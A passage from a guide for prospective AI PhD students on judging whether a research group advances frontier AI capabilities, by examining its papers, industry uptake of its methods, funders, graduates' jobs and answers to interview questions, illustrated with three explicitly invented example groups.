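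If students write only 49 to 69% of their papers with their advisor, the advisor's publication list omits between a third and a half of their work. An applicant can find the rest by searching for each student by name. The total will still be small. The computer scientists in the 2022 study averaged about four papers during the PhD, and at that rate six students produce about a dozen in three years, so a single paper changes a topic's share by about eight percentage points.

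Papers reflect decisions the group made a year or two earlier. A professor who has just moved from medical images to reasoning models will still have a publication list made up mostly of medical imaging papers. The newest students' projects and the most recent grants should therefore count for more than publication totals.

### Looking for uptake

An applicant can then check whether frontier developers use the group's methods. The methods' names can be searched for in the technical reports of companies that still publish them, such as DeepSeek, and in widely used software such as PyTorch and vLLM. A statement that the developers trained or ran a model with the method, or working code that uses it, is better evidence than a citation in a list of related work, which proves very little.

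Papers from the past three years may be too recent for this test, since even FlashAttention appeared two years before Llama 3. The search should therefore go back about six years, though students who have since left may have written the older papers. Questions from company engineers on a project's public code page can show interest sooner.

Finding no developer that uses a group's papers is weak evidence that the group has no effect. The leading closed companies seldom reveal their methods, and a group can also be unlucky. If each paper had a 10% chance of uptake, which is far above average, there would still be a 28% chance (0.9 to the power of 12) that no developer used any of twelve papers.

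Developers who adopt one of a group's methods won't necessarily want the next. In 2022 Dan Fu and Tri Dao worked together on both FlashAttention, which spread across the industry, and H3, which apparently didn't. An applicant who looked only at topics would have grouped the two papers together.

### Listing the funders

Researchers usually name their funders in a paper's acknowledgements. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) used these statements to trace company funding at ten top AI conferences. Between 2018 and 2022, about 10% of papers acknowledged funding from companies and 51% from public or non-profit bodies. The rest named no funder. An applicant can read the acknowledgements in one group's papers, then look up the public grants, whose summaries often describe what the professor has promised to deliver.

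Gnewuch and Ruas treat their figures as a lower bound, because acknowledgements don't record everything. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020) had the same problem with individual professors. It identified funding sources for 149 of them, of whom 77 had received money directly from large technology companies. Those 77 were 29% of all the professors in the study, which implies a total of about 265, so the study found no funding source for more than 40% of the professors. An applicant who finds no company money therefore can't assume that there is none.

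The terms of a group's funding matter much more than the name of the funder. A company may pay for robustness research that does nothing to speed up training, and a public grant may pay for a new optimizer, so company money doesn't show what the research is for. Kuznetsov notes that some funders restrict the topic, and others require reports, presentations or engineering work to fit the results into their own systems. A cautious applicant should worry more about a contract that lets a frontier developer choose the projects or see the code first than about a gift with no conditions.

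### Tracing former students

An applicant can list everybody who has left the group in the past six years and look up their first job, their present job and what they work on. The group's website may omit people who quit, so it helps to check old papers for names too. *Questions for advisors* suggests asking which companies graduates join, whether anybody dropped out and whether the advisor is planning a startup. A startup can take a group's methods and students straight into industry, as Geoffrey Hinton's did when Google bought it.

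Most new AI PhDs go into industry, so it is ordinary for a group to send most of its graduates to companies. The useful things to check are how many join frontier developers and which teams they join. Testing models for dangerous behavior at Anthropic has a different effect from working on pretraining there.

A short list of graduates' jobs can also mislead because the numbers are small. If each graduate had a 25% chance of joining a frontier developer, there would still be a 17% chance that three or more of the last six had done so. Some graduates may also have chosen the group because they already wanted such a job. The list is most useful as a guide to the offers and introductions a student is likely to get, which the student can refuse.

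### Asking the advisor and the students

In *Interviewing for grad school is a two-way street* (2024), Aneesa S., a graduate student at MIT, describes listing questions for potential advisors and working out an ideal answer to each. Doing this before the interview makes it harder for applicants to talk themselves into joining a famous group afterwards. *Visit Day(s)*, a guide from the University of Washington, also recommends asking several students the same questions and comparing their answers.

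The table lists questions about a group's effect on AI capabilities. Some are adapted from the published guides, which were mostly written for other purposes. Kuznetsov, for example, suggested asking about funding partly because some applicants object to military or company money.

| Question | Whom to ask | Answer that should worry a cautious applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose your current project? | Several students | The advisor chose all of them to fit grants |
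| When did a student last change topic, and what happened? | Students and advisor | The student lost their funding |
| Do any funders choose topics, read drafts or get code early? | Advisor | A frontier developer does all of these |
| Whose chips run your largest experiments? | Students | One frontier developer's |
| Does the advisor also work for a company? | Students and advisor | Yes, and student projects support that work |
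| How does the group decide what code and models to release? | Advisor | It releases everything without discussion |
| Has anybody ever delayed or withheld a result? | Students and advisor | The advisor finds the question absurd |
| What do recent graduates work on? | Former students | Mostly training frontier models |

Questions about past events are more useful than questions about intentions, because a professor can easily promise freedom but would find it harder to invent a student who changed topic last year. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* suggests asking whether the supervisor already has a clear plan for the new student and will reject most of the student's ideas. An applicant can test this by describing a project outside the current grants and noting the professor's response.

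Current students may not speak frankly about the advisor who has to approve their thesis, so former students are worth contacting too. An applicant doesn't need to begin with human extinction. Casper advised the panel's audience to be as good at discussing self-driving cars or biased models as AGI, and a question about how the group decides what to release will sound normal to most professors. A friendly answer isn't proof, so if the advisor says that students are free to avoid some topic, the applicant should ask for the name of one who did.

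If the answers are mixed, an applicant may still be able to join the group on different terms. A personal fellowship could pay for a different project, and a second advisor in another field could supervise it. Kuznetsov says adding an advisor later is almost always easier than removing one.

### Three invented groups

The three groups in this table are illustrations, and all their numbers are invented. Each group publishes roughly four papers per student over a PhD.

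| | Efficient training | Robustness | Medical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current students | 6 | 5 | 8 |
| Papers in the past three years | 14 | 12 | 16 |
| Bottleneck papers | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Methods that frontier developers use | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of funding from companies | 30% | 60% | 5% |
| Students who chose their own topic | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Graduates in the past six years | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| Graduates who joined frontier developers | 4 | 3 | 1 |

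The efficient-training group is the easiest to judge. Most of its papers address a bottleneck, an open model's developers used one of its optimizers, and all four of the graduates who joined frontier developers work on pretraining. The optimizer's adoption could be luck, since ten papers that each had a 2% chance of being adopted would produce at least one adoption 18% of the time. But the paper topics, the graduates' jobs and the lack of freedom to choose projects all suggest that a student there would advance capabilities. A cautious applicant should probably decline unless the advisor agrees to a different project with separate funding. Even then, the applicant should find out who maintains the group's training code.

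The robustness group is better than it first appears. One frontier developer provides 60% of its budget, which is all of its company money, and three of its six graduates have gone to frontier developers. The applicant asks and learns that the money is a gift, that the company sees drafts four weeks before publication, and that four of the five students chose their own topics. Two of those three graduates work on safety and the third trains models to reason, so only one graduate in six went to work on capabilities, compared with four in seven from the first group. The papers probably have little effect on capabilities, and seeing drafts early gives the company at most a few weeks' advantage.

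A group's research topics could change quickly if its funding changes. Suppose a company's gift to the group ends next year, and the company offers to renew it for research on coding agents. A student who joined to study robustness might then have to choose between working on coding agents and looking for other funding. The applicant should ask the advisor what would happen to existing students in that case, and treat a vague answer as a reason to apply for a fellowship.

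The medical imaging group is the safest choice for most of its students. Hospitals and public health agencies provide nearly all of its money, and 14 of its 16 papers improve the analysis of particular kinds of scan. The other two describe a way to pretrain a model on images and text with far fewer examples. The students tested it on ordinary photographs as well as scans, and it worked on both, so it is bottleneck work even though it comes from a medical group. No frontier developer has used it yet, partly because the first of the two papers came out only last spring.

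An applicant who joined that project could easily advance capabilities more than anybody in the robustness group, while one who joined the tumour project would hardly advance them. Only two of the eight students chose their own topics, so the applicant needs to know which project the advisor has in mind before accepting an offer. If the advisor can't say, the group's good average is much less reassuring.

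An applicant who thinks faster AI progress is harmless can ignore these checks and choose a group by how well it trains students. For an applicant worried mainly about published methods, the group's papers and how much others use them matter most. For one worried about supplying staff to frontier developers, the jobs former students took matter more, although an applicant confident of turning down a job at a frontier developer can largely disregard them.

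### Whether anyone has tested such judgements

Gleave, Rogers-Smith, Kuznetsov and the panel members offer experience rather than measurements, and none of them reports checking whether a judgement about a group's capability impact turned out to be right. Gnewuch and Ruas measured funding and citations, but a paper can have thousands of citations without any developer using its method. The procedure described here is also untested.

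Researchers could in principle test such predictions by showing raters the papers, funders and graduates of 300 groups as they stood at the end of 2019, asking how likely each group was to produce a method that frontier developers would use, and comparing the answers with what happened. But successes are rare. Barnett's list includes only four academic methods from 2018 onwards. If four of the 300 groups had succeeded, a rater who answered "no" every time would be right about almost 99% of them without helping applicants choose between groups. The test would have to measure whether the successful groups received higher ratings than the others, and four successes are too few to show that with any confidence.

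Until there is better data, an applicant can reasonably distinguish the efficient-training group from the tumour project, but shouldn't give weight to a small difference between two robustness groups.
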